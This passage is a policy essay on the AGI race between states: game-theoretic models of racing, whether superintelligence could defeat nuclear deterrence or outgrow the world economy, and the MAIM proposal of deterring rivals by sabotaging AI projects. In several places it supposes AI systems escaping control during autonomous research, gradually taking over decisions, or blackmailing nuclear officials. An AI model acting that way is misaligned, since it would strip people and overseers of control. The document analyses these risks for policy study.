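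They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI could arrive in any round and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose the gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared cost by 5, and a country earns 1 more per round when both keep to the normal pace than it would by accelerating alone. If each country must commit to one pace, mutual restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below about 17 percent. If countries can instead punish a defector by accelerating permanently, restraint can last if AGI is distant enough and steady development earns more than a mutual race. In both versions, profits from ordinary AI restrain the countries less as AGI gets closer.

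*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. The RAND paper begins with a single-round game between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated rounds, and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the situation less stable. Cooperation on non-proliferation becomes possible when he includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Repetition can therefore help or hurt, depending on what the rivals can do to each other between rounds. Root still agrees with Abraham and colleagues that fear of a shared disaster can support cooperation, while a larger advantage for the winner makes cooperation harder.

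Much of the dispute over the right label is about which decision to model. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* separates building nuclear weapons from using them, and treats their use under mutual assured destruction as a stag hunt, in which each side can choose not to launch if it trusts the other to do the same. Building a superintelligence might be hard to separate from using it, since finishing the system could itself give its owner a decisive advantage or release something nobody can control.

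### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is against a state's own interests. They begin with the beliefs that usually motivate racing: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it alone would give a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and somebody else is racing or probably will. These beliefs suggest a prisoner's dilemma in which the best outcome for a state is racing alone, followed by mutual restraint, a mutual race, and holding back alone.

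They first reduce the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing increases several risks. Even perfectly aligned AI could enable a dictatorship, provoke a preventive war, or gradually take over decisions from people. Racing also harms safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next. Detecting a dangerous system also does little good if competition makes it impossible to stop.

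Next, they reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, since the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. A rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project, and an intelligence explosion might leave nobody in control. Racing is then no better than restraint if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. The argument succeeds only when they finally raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because deterrence and cooperation could reduce the risks. This change turns the game into a trust dilemma, but it assumes much of what a sceptical government would want them to prove.

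Their better argument is that a government that races may convince its rival that it has to race too. In 2025 they saw no real race between the United States and China, citing low government investment in frontier AI, the movement of researchers between companies and countries, and the open release of many leading models. Such evidence dates quickly, but the danger of a self-fulfilling prophecy does not depend on it. By contrast, Sarah Kreps argues in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability.

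Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they find that certainty unrealistic. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race that has already begun, in which each side expects the other to deploy AGI if it does not. Suppose that deployment costs 1 and has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, the winner gets the whole value of the AGI and the loser gets nothing. If it is unsafe, each side loses 100. When the AGI is worth 10, the side that deploys first expects to lose 13, while the side that waits expects to lose 20. Both sides would therefore rush to deploy, even though each expects to end up worse off than if neither deployed.

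The expected loss from catastrophe is 20 for both sides, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. A state will rush to deploy any AGI worth more than 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the AGI is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. This result holds only if the rival would deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If one side's restraint could persuade the other to wait, or if a second project added its own risk, the losses would no longer cancel out.

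Fear of losing control can even speed up the race. Suppose a state thinks its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe but its rival's only 70 percent. Letting the rival deploy first then carries a 30 percent risk, compared with 20 percent if the state deploys first itself. It would rather deploy first even if its AI had no economic value. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". Leaders can therefore warn sincerely about uncontrolled AI and still race, if each believes the other side is more careless.

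### Whether a rival threatens either way

Hendrycks and colleagues believe a rival's AI project is a threat whether or not the rival keeps control of it. If they are right, a government could decide to stop the project without first settling which outcome was more likely, and leaders with very different views of AI could agree on policy.

In the two-state game, this holds for the rival's project. A state that holds back while its rival races can expect −10 if the rival is certain to keep control, −28 if the rival has a 20 percent chance of losing control, and −100 if the rival is certain to lose it. The state does not benefit from the rival's race at any level of risk. The claim would be weaker if the winner intended to share its gains, or if the loser benefited as it does in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

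But the two motives lead to different choices about a state's own project. Suppose one leader thinks the risk of losing control is 2 percent and another thinks it is 30 percent. Both want to stop their rival. Once they had done so, the first would expect to gain 7.8 by finishing superintelligence alone and so would want a monopoly, while the second would expect to lose 23 and so would want nobody to build it. They would end up with the same outcome only if their rivals could stop them too, so the convergence that Hendrycks and colleagues expect depends on each side being able to sabotage the other.

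### Different remedies, thresholds and partners

One way to reduce the fear of domination is to make losing less terrible. Tan suggests guaranteeing the loser a share of the winner's gains. In the example with an 80 percent chance of safety, the loser would need about 49 percent of the gains, close to an equal split, to remove the incentive to deploy too early. But a winner with a decisive advantage might refuse to share them, because of the same commitment problem that can cause preventive war. Sharing the gains would not directly make the AI controllable either, although it could give engineers more time to work on that.

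*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates four strategies against each danger. It rates an American national project as high risk for loss of control, war and a bad permanent outcome such as a global dictatorship, but low risk for misuse by malicious actors. It rates an internationally coordinated halt as low risk for loss of control, war and misuse, but medium risk for a bad permanent outcome. A standoff based on threats of sabotage is rated medium risk for loss of control and high risk for war. The ratings come from researchers who think that superintelligence built soon would escape control by default. Someone who thought control was easy would rate the national project much more favourably, at least from the American side.

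A government would also watch for different warning signs depending on which fear it held. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a state with AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one only slightly behind. A government worried about domination would therefore watch the gap, and might accept two rivals at levels 30 and 29. But both projects would be much too dangerous if engineers could safely handle AI only up to level 20. A large lead could help with safety, since the leader could pause without falling behind, but it would also frighten the rival. An agreement to keep pace with each other would therefore address the risk of domination, and an agreement to stop at level 20 would address the risk of losing control.

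The two fears also call for different partners. A state that fears domination has reason to join its allies against the strongest rival, and it can ignore countries and companies too weak to dominate anyone. A state that fears losing control of AI needs the cooperation of every project capable of building dangerous AI, including those run by its rivals, its allies and private companies, because each project adds to the risk. If five projects each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23 percent.

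The difference matters when a government has to decide whether to help a rival's engineers make their AI safer, since that help could also make the AI more useful for domination. If the rival is already racing alone, reducing its risk of losing control from 20 to 5 percent improves the other state's expected payoff from −28 to −14.5. With these numbers, helping is worthwhile even though it makes the rival's victory more likely. Helping would stop being worthwhile only if the government thought living under the rival was at least as bad as a loss of control.

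## Whether superintelligence could let one state dominate the others

A government has much less to fear from a rival's superintelligence if its own nuclear weapons would still protect it. Aschenbrenner thinks they would not, because he expects superintelligence to let its owner destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before the adversary can use them. Fearon, whose bargaining theory explains why a declining state might attack, argues otherwise in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay in the 2025 collection from Perry World House.

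Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so population and industry mattered a great deal. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion, and American pressure has not stopped its weapons programme. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made a similar argument in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, in which Winter-Levy put the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over the North at 1,000 to one. If so large an advantage has done so little to make North Korea comply, even explosive growth from AI might not give a state much more power to coerce others.

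North Korea is protected by a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first attack. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the weapons before launch, shoot them down in flight, or block the launch order.

### Why stopping 99 percent is not enough

Suppose a rival can launch 1,000 warheads. An attacker that stops 99 percent of them, on the ground or in the air, still lets 10 through, and each could destroy the center of a large city. If each warhead has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need a 99.999 percent chance of stopping each one.

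Real failures would be correlated. A search method that worked on one submarine might work on all of them, and a software fault might let hundreds of warheads through together. A clean success is therefore more likely than 1 in 23,000, but it still requires an enormous system to work the first time anyone uses it. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic test.

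Some strategists don't think an attacker needs to stop every warhead. Winter-Levy describes a "damage limitation" school, long reflected in American policy, which sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. This school would see great value in raising the share of warheads stopped from 90 to 99 percent, because that would cut the number arriving from 100 to 10 and make threats to escalate more believable. Most academic theorists reply that 10 warheads would still be a catastrophe and that no sane leader would accept it. They are probably right about a deliberate attack, but a state with a good but imperfect shield might still take more risks in a crisis, and its rivals would have to allow for that.

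### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An AI-assisted search would combine faint clues from sonar, detectors that register a steel hull's magnetic field, and radar satellites that look for the wake a submarine leaves on the surface.

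*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that such a search could succeed. Pimpale imagines a dense constellation of radar satellites, and others whose lasers could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. Part of this is already under way, as the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

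The countermeasures are often cheap. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, jam sensors, or keep its submarines close to home, where it can defend them. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea that Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. The attacker also has to find every submarine at once. If ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one escapes. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

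Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges and move at night or under cloud. These trucks are probably more vulnerable to AI than submarines are, because spy satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and AI is good at sorting images. Finding a truck sooner reduces the area an attacker has to bombard. A launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite last saw it, but only within about 28 square kilometres after three minutes.

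Even then, the warhead has to reach the truck. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low, fast path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, but the truck could drive 10 kilometres in that time. The attacker would have to keep tracking the truck and steer the missile in flight. A defender can make this harder by hanging nets over roads, building dummy trucks, driving faster, or destroying satellites once a crisis has begun. Most of these measures don't require advanced AI.

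Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further, arguing that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, even for a superintelligence. Winter-Levy is unsure about this claim, and even if it is true, a search that works well enough most of the time might still be possible. Geist's more convincing argument, as Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes it, is that AI may improve deception and become a "fog of war machine". An AI that can learn to recognise a launcher in satellite images can also help design a realistic dummy.

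### Shooting down what survives

A missile shield against Russia or China would have to track hundreds of missiles travelling at up to 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads, usually in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

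Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defense. In an illustrative example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defense. The defender could afford to keep up if interceptors cost only $100,000, but that would be a hundredfold drop, and Pimpale predicts that AI will make military hardware only about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold drop would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile, and one convincing decoy per missile would then double the defender's cost.

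Even the tenfold prediction looks optimistic. Pimpale supports it with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 percent. If AI eliminated both, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching their rockets by 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that most of the price of components also pays for engineering. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts might cost a few thousand. This is a good reason to expect large savings, but physical work and materials would still limit them.

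The argument also requires the rival's costs to stay the same. If the rival's AI is a year behind and makes its missiles ten times cheaper a year later, the old cost ratio returns. Pimpale's scenario is therefore dangerous only if the AI gap is wide and lasts long enough for one side to build an enormous amount of hardware that the other cannot match.

A perfect missile shield would also leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that a desperate government could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country along drug routes, or release underwater drones near its ports. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields there. Hiding bombs in foreign cities would be a horrifying way to deter an attack, since one could go off by accident or be stolen, but the possibility of doing so makes complete safety from retaliation very hard to achieve.

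### Blocking the order to launch

An attacker might instead disable the systems that detect an attack and carry orders, rather than the weapons themselves. America's network has more than 150 such systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command posts. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken these networks, and the hardest to assess. Rendall and colleagues also warn that AI could undermine cyber defences and threaten command and control in new ways. Evidence from 2026 supports some of this concern. Pimpale cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that showed how well AI can find software vulnerabilities, but thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-warning system outright. An attacker might still use such flaws to confuse the system,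 delay it, or make its operators doubt what they saw.

A state can protect its most important systems by disconnecting them from other networks and using paper code tables that only the sender and receiver hold. It can also use AI to look for its own vulnerabilities. Unlike an ordinary hacker, the attacker can't test its attack on the real target without risking discovery, and a discovered test could look like the beginning of a nuclear war. The attacker could practice on a simulated network instead, but the simulation would only be as accurate as its knowledge of the real network, which is kept very secret.

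Cutting a state's communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order a nuclear response. Russia's dead hand system was also meant to launch without the country's leaders. A cyberattack is therefore more useful for delaying retaliation than for disarming a state, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before communications recovered.

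Fearon admits one large exception. If AGI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people who run its nuclear force, disconnecting the computers would not help. He considers this fanciful, and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. He also objects that in these debates one side often invents a new AI power each time the other finds a countermeasure. This is a fair criticism of how people argue, but it doesn't show that a real superintelligence would lack surprising powers.

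### How quickly each side can adapt

Most of these countermeasures work only if the defender has time to use them. Winter-Levy says the key question is whether AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. If it does, those states are exposed until they catch up.

Building new submarines and warheads takes far too long to keep up with rapid AI progress. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that America's first Columbia-class missile submarine, begun in 2020, is due to be finished in 2031, and that even modest warhead changes typically take a decade. It still judges that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of a destabilising arms race. Nets, decoys and new patrol routines can be introduced much faster, and a government worried about AI would do well to prepare them before it needs them.

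The Cold War offers a mild precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviets were slow to adapt, but the United States never came close to being able to destroy their whole nuclear force.

An attacker's preparations could also reveal its plans. Rivals would see thousands of satellites and interceptors for years before they were ready. But they might not notice a state getting better at analysing data it already collects, so their mobile launchers could become vulnerable without their knowing it. This is the most worrying version of the argument, because rivals would have no warning to prompt a defence. The attacker would still need to trust its new analysis enough to risk retaliation against its cities.

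### Dominance below the nuclear level

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish subnuclear dominance from strategic monopoly, and Fearon's essay argues mostly against the possibility of strategic monopoly. Even if that argument is right, a state with superintelligence might still be able to wreck a rival's infrastructure, win a conventional battle, or take territory that the rival would not risk its cities to defend.

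Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side could overpower its opponent. In a nuclear crisis, the losing side can keep raising the risk of nuclear war, so the result depends partly on which side cares more. A state facing conquest cares about as much as it can, so demanding its surrender is very dangerous. It might well give way over a distant island or a trade rule.

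Taiwan is between these extremes. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. But he expects AGI to favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground. A government could thus keep its independence but lose much of its influence abroad. Countries without nuclear weapons or a dependable nuclear ally have even more to fear, because the argument about retaliation doesn't apply to them.

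### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state might also dominate by becoming vastly richer. Researchers at OpenAI point out that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic change have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons. The marine chronometer, for instance, was built to help merchant ships find their longitude, but it also helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

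Suppose a state produces 25 percent of world output and grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. After ten years its output is 13.8 times as large as at the start, the rest of the world's is 1.34 times as large, and its share is about 77 percent. If the rest of the world reaches 30 percent growth sooner, the leader's share stops rising at that point:

| When the rest of the world also starts growing by 30% a year | Leader's share from then on |
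|---|---|
| After nine months | 28% |
| After two years | 35% |
| After five years | 52% |
| After ten years | 77% |

A brief lead therefore makes a country richer but not dominant. Even if its economy grows faster than any large economy ever has, the leader needs about five years to overtake all other countries combined.

It is uncertain whether growth of 30 percent a year is possible. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* calls growth above that rate "explosive", and notes that income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. It argues that if AI can do nearly all work, an economy can use its output to make more workers, which make more output. The main objections are that research keeps getting harder and that a few tasks AI cannot do could hold back everything else. Building power stations and running clinical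 trials, for example, would still take time. The report concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

If it did happen, growth might keep accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a model in which bigger economies grow faster:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose two blocs have the same technology, do not trade with each other, and differ only in starting size, one with 60 percent of world output and the other with 40 percent. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger one's share has risen to 86 percent.

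In the same model, the United States could not do this alone if it started with 25 percent of world output, because the countries producing the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and grow faster. It would first have to produce more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is plausible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, but they would have to stay united while shutting out everyone else, and a member might reasonably worry about being shut out next.

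Dependence on imports is another obstacle, since no country can make advanced chips by itself. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might initially cut output to a third. A leading country that expected its economy to double every year might accept that loss, or threaten to end trade in order to negotiate better terms.

Forethought's most serious reason for doubt is that other countries could copy the leading country's technology. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most factories, machines and workers are. An American AI might teach a German factory to build robots, which would give Germany the robots. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. This would make its own companies poorer for a while, and they would fight it. A small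 group that had seized power could ignore them more easily. So could a country that captured most of the resources in space, though Forethought is unsure whether a moderate lead on Earth would be enough to capture them.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) modelled two competing economies and tracked the gaps in their AI technology, their use of it and their hardware. In some of the thousands of simulations, copying and slow investment closed the gap. In others, a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without an intelligence explosion, because widespread use of AI produced experience that improved the technology and profits that paid for more hardware. A follower did much better if it acted while the gap was small. The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and stays under control, so it is better at showing how dominance could arise than how likely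 dominance is.

Wealth would make it easier for the leader to afford attempts to overcome a rival's nuclear weapons, though it would not overcome them directly. The $3.5 trillion shield would cost about 0.6 percent of America's present output each year. After a decade of 30 percent annual growth, that share would fall to about 0.04 percent, and the government could afford to try many expensive ideas that might not work.

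### How long a lead would last

In late 2026, estimates put China's best models at most about nine months behind America's. That lead is much too short for building the satellites, interceptors and underwater drones in Pimpale's scenario, unless AI greatly speeds up construction or the gap widens. America's advantage in computing power could widen it, since spies can steal algorithms but not data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that, as of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of computing power for AI, and China had 15 percent.

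Followers have other ways to catch up. Forethought notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it released a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer questions. That graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train on the answers of models that companies sell access to. *Sharper* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes Chinese open-source models as "increasingly capable". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* observes that Chinese developers are also competing on things other than having the most advanced model. The gap between the best models may therefore overstate America's overall advantage.

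Espionage might get harder, though. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that once AIs do all the research, no human will know the important secrets, so no human can leak them. The commenter adds that the leader's AI would be better at stopping cyberattacks, and thinks that with a head start of years, or maybe even months, a small nation could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it. This is the best argument that today's rapid copying may not continue, but it assumes that the leading company hides its best AI from customers as well as spies. Once the company sells products the AI invented, rivals can buy them and take them apart.

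AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to gain a lead big enough for hegemony, partly because even many optimistic researchers doubt that AI will suddenly start improving itself much faster than people could. That argument is weaker now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research. The country that led in AGI would also not necessarily benefit from it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, examines how either country might lose geopolitical influence as well as gain it.

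In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that there will be no single moment at which one state can impose its will. He expects superintelligence to come from many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. Many advantages will take years to matter because scientists will have to validate discoveries and factories will have to make the products. He proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats against AI projects.

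Small steps can still add up quickly. If a thousand happen in a year, a rival six months behind is 500 steps behind. Mazarr's point about unevenness is stronger, especially for nuclear weapons, because a disarming attack requires success in many fields at once. An AI brilliant at analysing satellite images but mediocre at underwater engineering might find every missile truck but miss the submarines.

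Gradual progress would also give rivals more chance to respond. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would probably notice an American intelligence explosion that took months or years. A much faster one might take China by surprise, and a much slower one might not give the United States a decisive advantage.

### What a rival might believe

The evidence suggests that present leads in AI are unlikely to let one state lastingly dominate a major nuclear power, though a wide and growing gap could change that. Even so, a rival government could react without being convinced that domination was likely. An attacker needs to be nearly certain that its strike will work, while a defender might find even a 5 percent chance of losing its deterrent intolerable.

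Russia has already reacted this way to a much less impressive technology. American missile defences cannot stop a full Russian attack. Yet Fearon notes that Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to avoid such defences, partly because of worries about them and America's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russia was preparing for the possibility that those defences would improve. Superintelligence is much harder to assess than a missile interceptor, so governments would have even more reason to prepare for the worst.

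Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the mere impression that an adversary could locate nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. A frightened government could build more warheads, let junior officers launch them, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. These steps would make its deterrent harder to destroy but also make an accidental war more likely. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is improbable even if a leader believes AI has improved its chances of success. Like Rendall and colleagues, he worries more about mutual fear in a crisis.

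Mazarr also expects perceptions to matter at least as much as reality, but reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat. If those accounts are right, the fear of domination is not yet strong enough to drive Chinese policy. That could change quickly if an American laboratory announced that its AI had begun to improve itself. China's leaders would then have to decide how to respond long before anyone could show whether a decisive advantage was real.

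## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects

A government that cannot tell whether a rival's AI lead will become decisive could try to sabotage the rival's project rather than wait to find out. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that a leader who expects this has little reason to make the bid. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It is the most fully developed account of how fear of domination could produce restraint, and critics have attacked almost every step of it.

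### How the threat is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) define in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as opposed to research in which AI only assists people. It could set off an intelligence explosion and, with minimal human oversight, escape control.

The possible responses form an escalation ladder, from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A government that starts near the bottom gives its rival a chance to back down. It might not have to act at all. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the threat alone could cause countries to police themselves and avoid provocative projects.

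Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to make this standoff less likely to end in war. Rivals would tell each other which projects they find intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them so heavily that only a major attack could stop the work. Inspections would gradually replace spying.

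### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM is both a prediction about rivals' behavior and advice to governments. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that AI powers, which they believe can already sabotage each other's projects, will do so if one of them gets too close to dominance. Their paper presents this as the existing state of affairs, but in their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote more cautiously that the world "may soon enter" such a dynamic. They advise governments to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage and manage the resulting standoff.

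In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs the two. A reply posted beneath their article concedes that the paper could have been clearer. According to the reply, the prediction depends on frontier AI's current need for vast concentrations of computing power, which states can monitor and disable. If that changes, states that value the standoff would have to take steps to preserve it, for example by keeping their computing power in a few places even when they no longer needed to.

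Whether the standoff will happen is a separate question from whether it is desirable. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks why states were not already threatening or sabotaging AI projects, apart from restricting exports. Their restraint is awkward for the prediction. Hendrycks could fairly answer that no project had yet begun a recursion, but then the theory has not really been tested.

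Abecassis takes a checklist of seven conditions from the deterrence literature. Most of the argument over MAIM is about whether rivals could see a dangerous project, whether both sides would know what was forbidden, whether sabotage would work, and whether anyone would dare to try it. Deterrence needs all four, and if each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 41 percent.

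### Whether rivals could see the project

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States or China could follow the other's progress well enough for this kind of deterrence to work. Spies who counted chips and data centres could still miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations. Analysts might also not understand a breakthrough until it was over, especially if the work was spread across many laboratories.

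A government could make a terrible mistake by sabotaging a harmless project or by overlooking a dangerous one. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and order sabotage. Alternatively, they miss a powerful new kind of model, and China wins unopposed. Each government knows that the other might attack on bad evidence, which gives it a reason to attack first. Governments would also try to mislead each other about their progress, and a target could not easily tell whether a spy had come to monitor its project or to copy it.

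Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also think today's projects are easy to watch, because security at most AI companies is poor and frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

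Secrecy does make any race dangerous, but MAIM relies on governments acting on what they think they see, which makes false alarms more dangerous. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of bidding for dominance in any given year, and an intelligence agency raises the alarm in 90 percent of years with a bid and 10 percent of years without one. Over 1,000 such years, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 percent, more than four-fifths of its alarms would be right. An escalation ladder also helps, since a government could respond to a doubtful alarm with more spying or a private warning.

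But it is unclear how rivals would come to accept inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat would have to be tied to a forbidden activity that the state cannot monitor until it has inspections. He suggests that the state could avoid this problem by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks a lot like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a more gradual process in which governments begin with espionage, find the standoff uncomfortable, and agree to inspections to make it safer. That avoids the circularity if espionage is good enough at the start, which Arnold doubts.

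### Whether both sides would know where the line is

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI progress comes in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney argue that this invites "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify a response. If the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence, China would have no obvious point at which to act.

Abecassis objects that an intelligence recursion is a poor line to draw, since by then the rival may be very close to a decisive advantage. An earlier line would be safer but harder to define. Training a model to be excellent at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, even if the developer doesn't intend that. Developers cannot reliably predict how good a new model will be, and they can make it much more capable after training by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to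 judge all of this from a distance. Abecassis would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, even though that would delay some of AI's benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fleet of AIs autonomously building the next generation is a clear enough threshold, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test it. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian pilots flying near NATO countries. The risk of being shot down restrains them even though they don't know exactly what would provoke it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a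 threshold, and suggest that rivals could keep talking until the threshold became clearer.

These examples show that a government can be vague about its response. They are less convincing as evidence that it can be vague about the act it forbids. A state that blacks out another country's power grid knows it has done it, but a company that hands more and more of its research to AI may not know when the research became "fully autonomous". At OpenAI, people still set the priorities for the AI agents. If those people approved the AI's proposals without changing them, the United States could plausibly say that humans were in charge, and China could plausibly say that a recursion had begun.

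### Whether sabotage would work

Sabotage can deter a project by making it likely to fail (deterrence by denial) or by making the state behind it worse off even if the project succeeds (deterrence by punishment). Denial is usually less provocative. MAIM is meant to rely mainly on denial, but Abecassis doubts that sabotage could keep a major power from developing superintelligence. Developers who find that someone has tampered with a model's training can go back to an earlier copy. An attack on hardware would have to reach equipment of different types under different owners before anyone could stop it. He thinks such attacks would delay a rival but not stop it.

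Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, doubted that a wider attack was possible. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, so a threatened government might as well continue in the hope that its programme survives.

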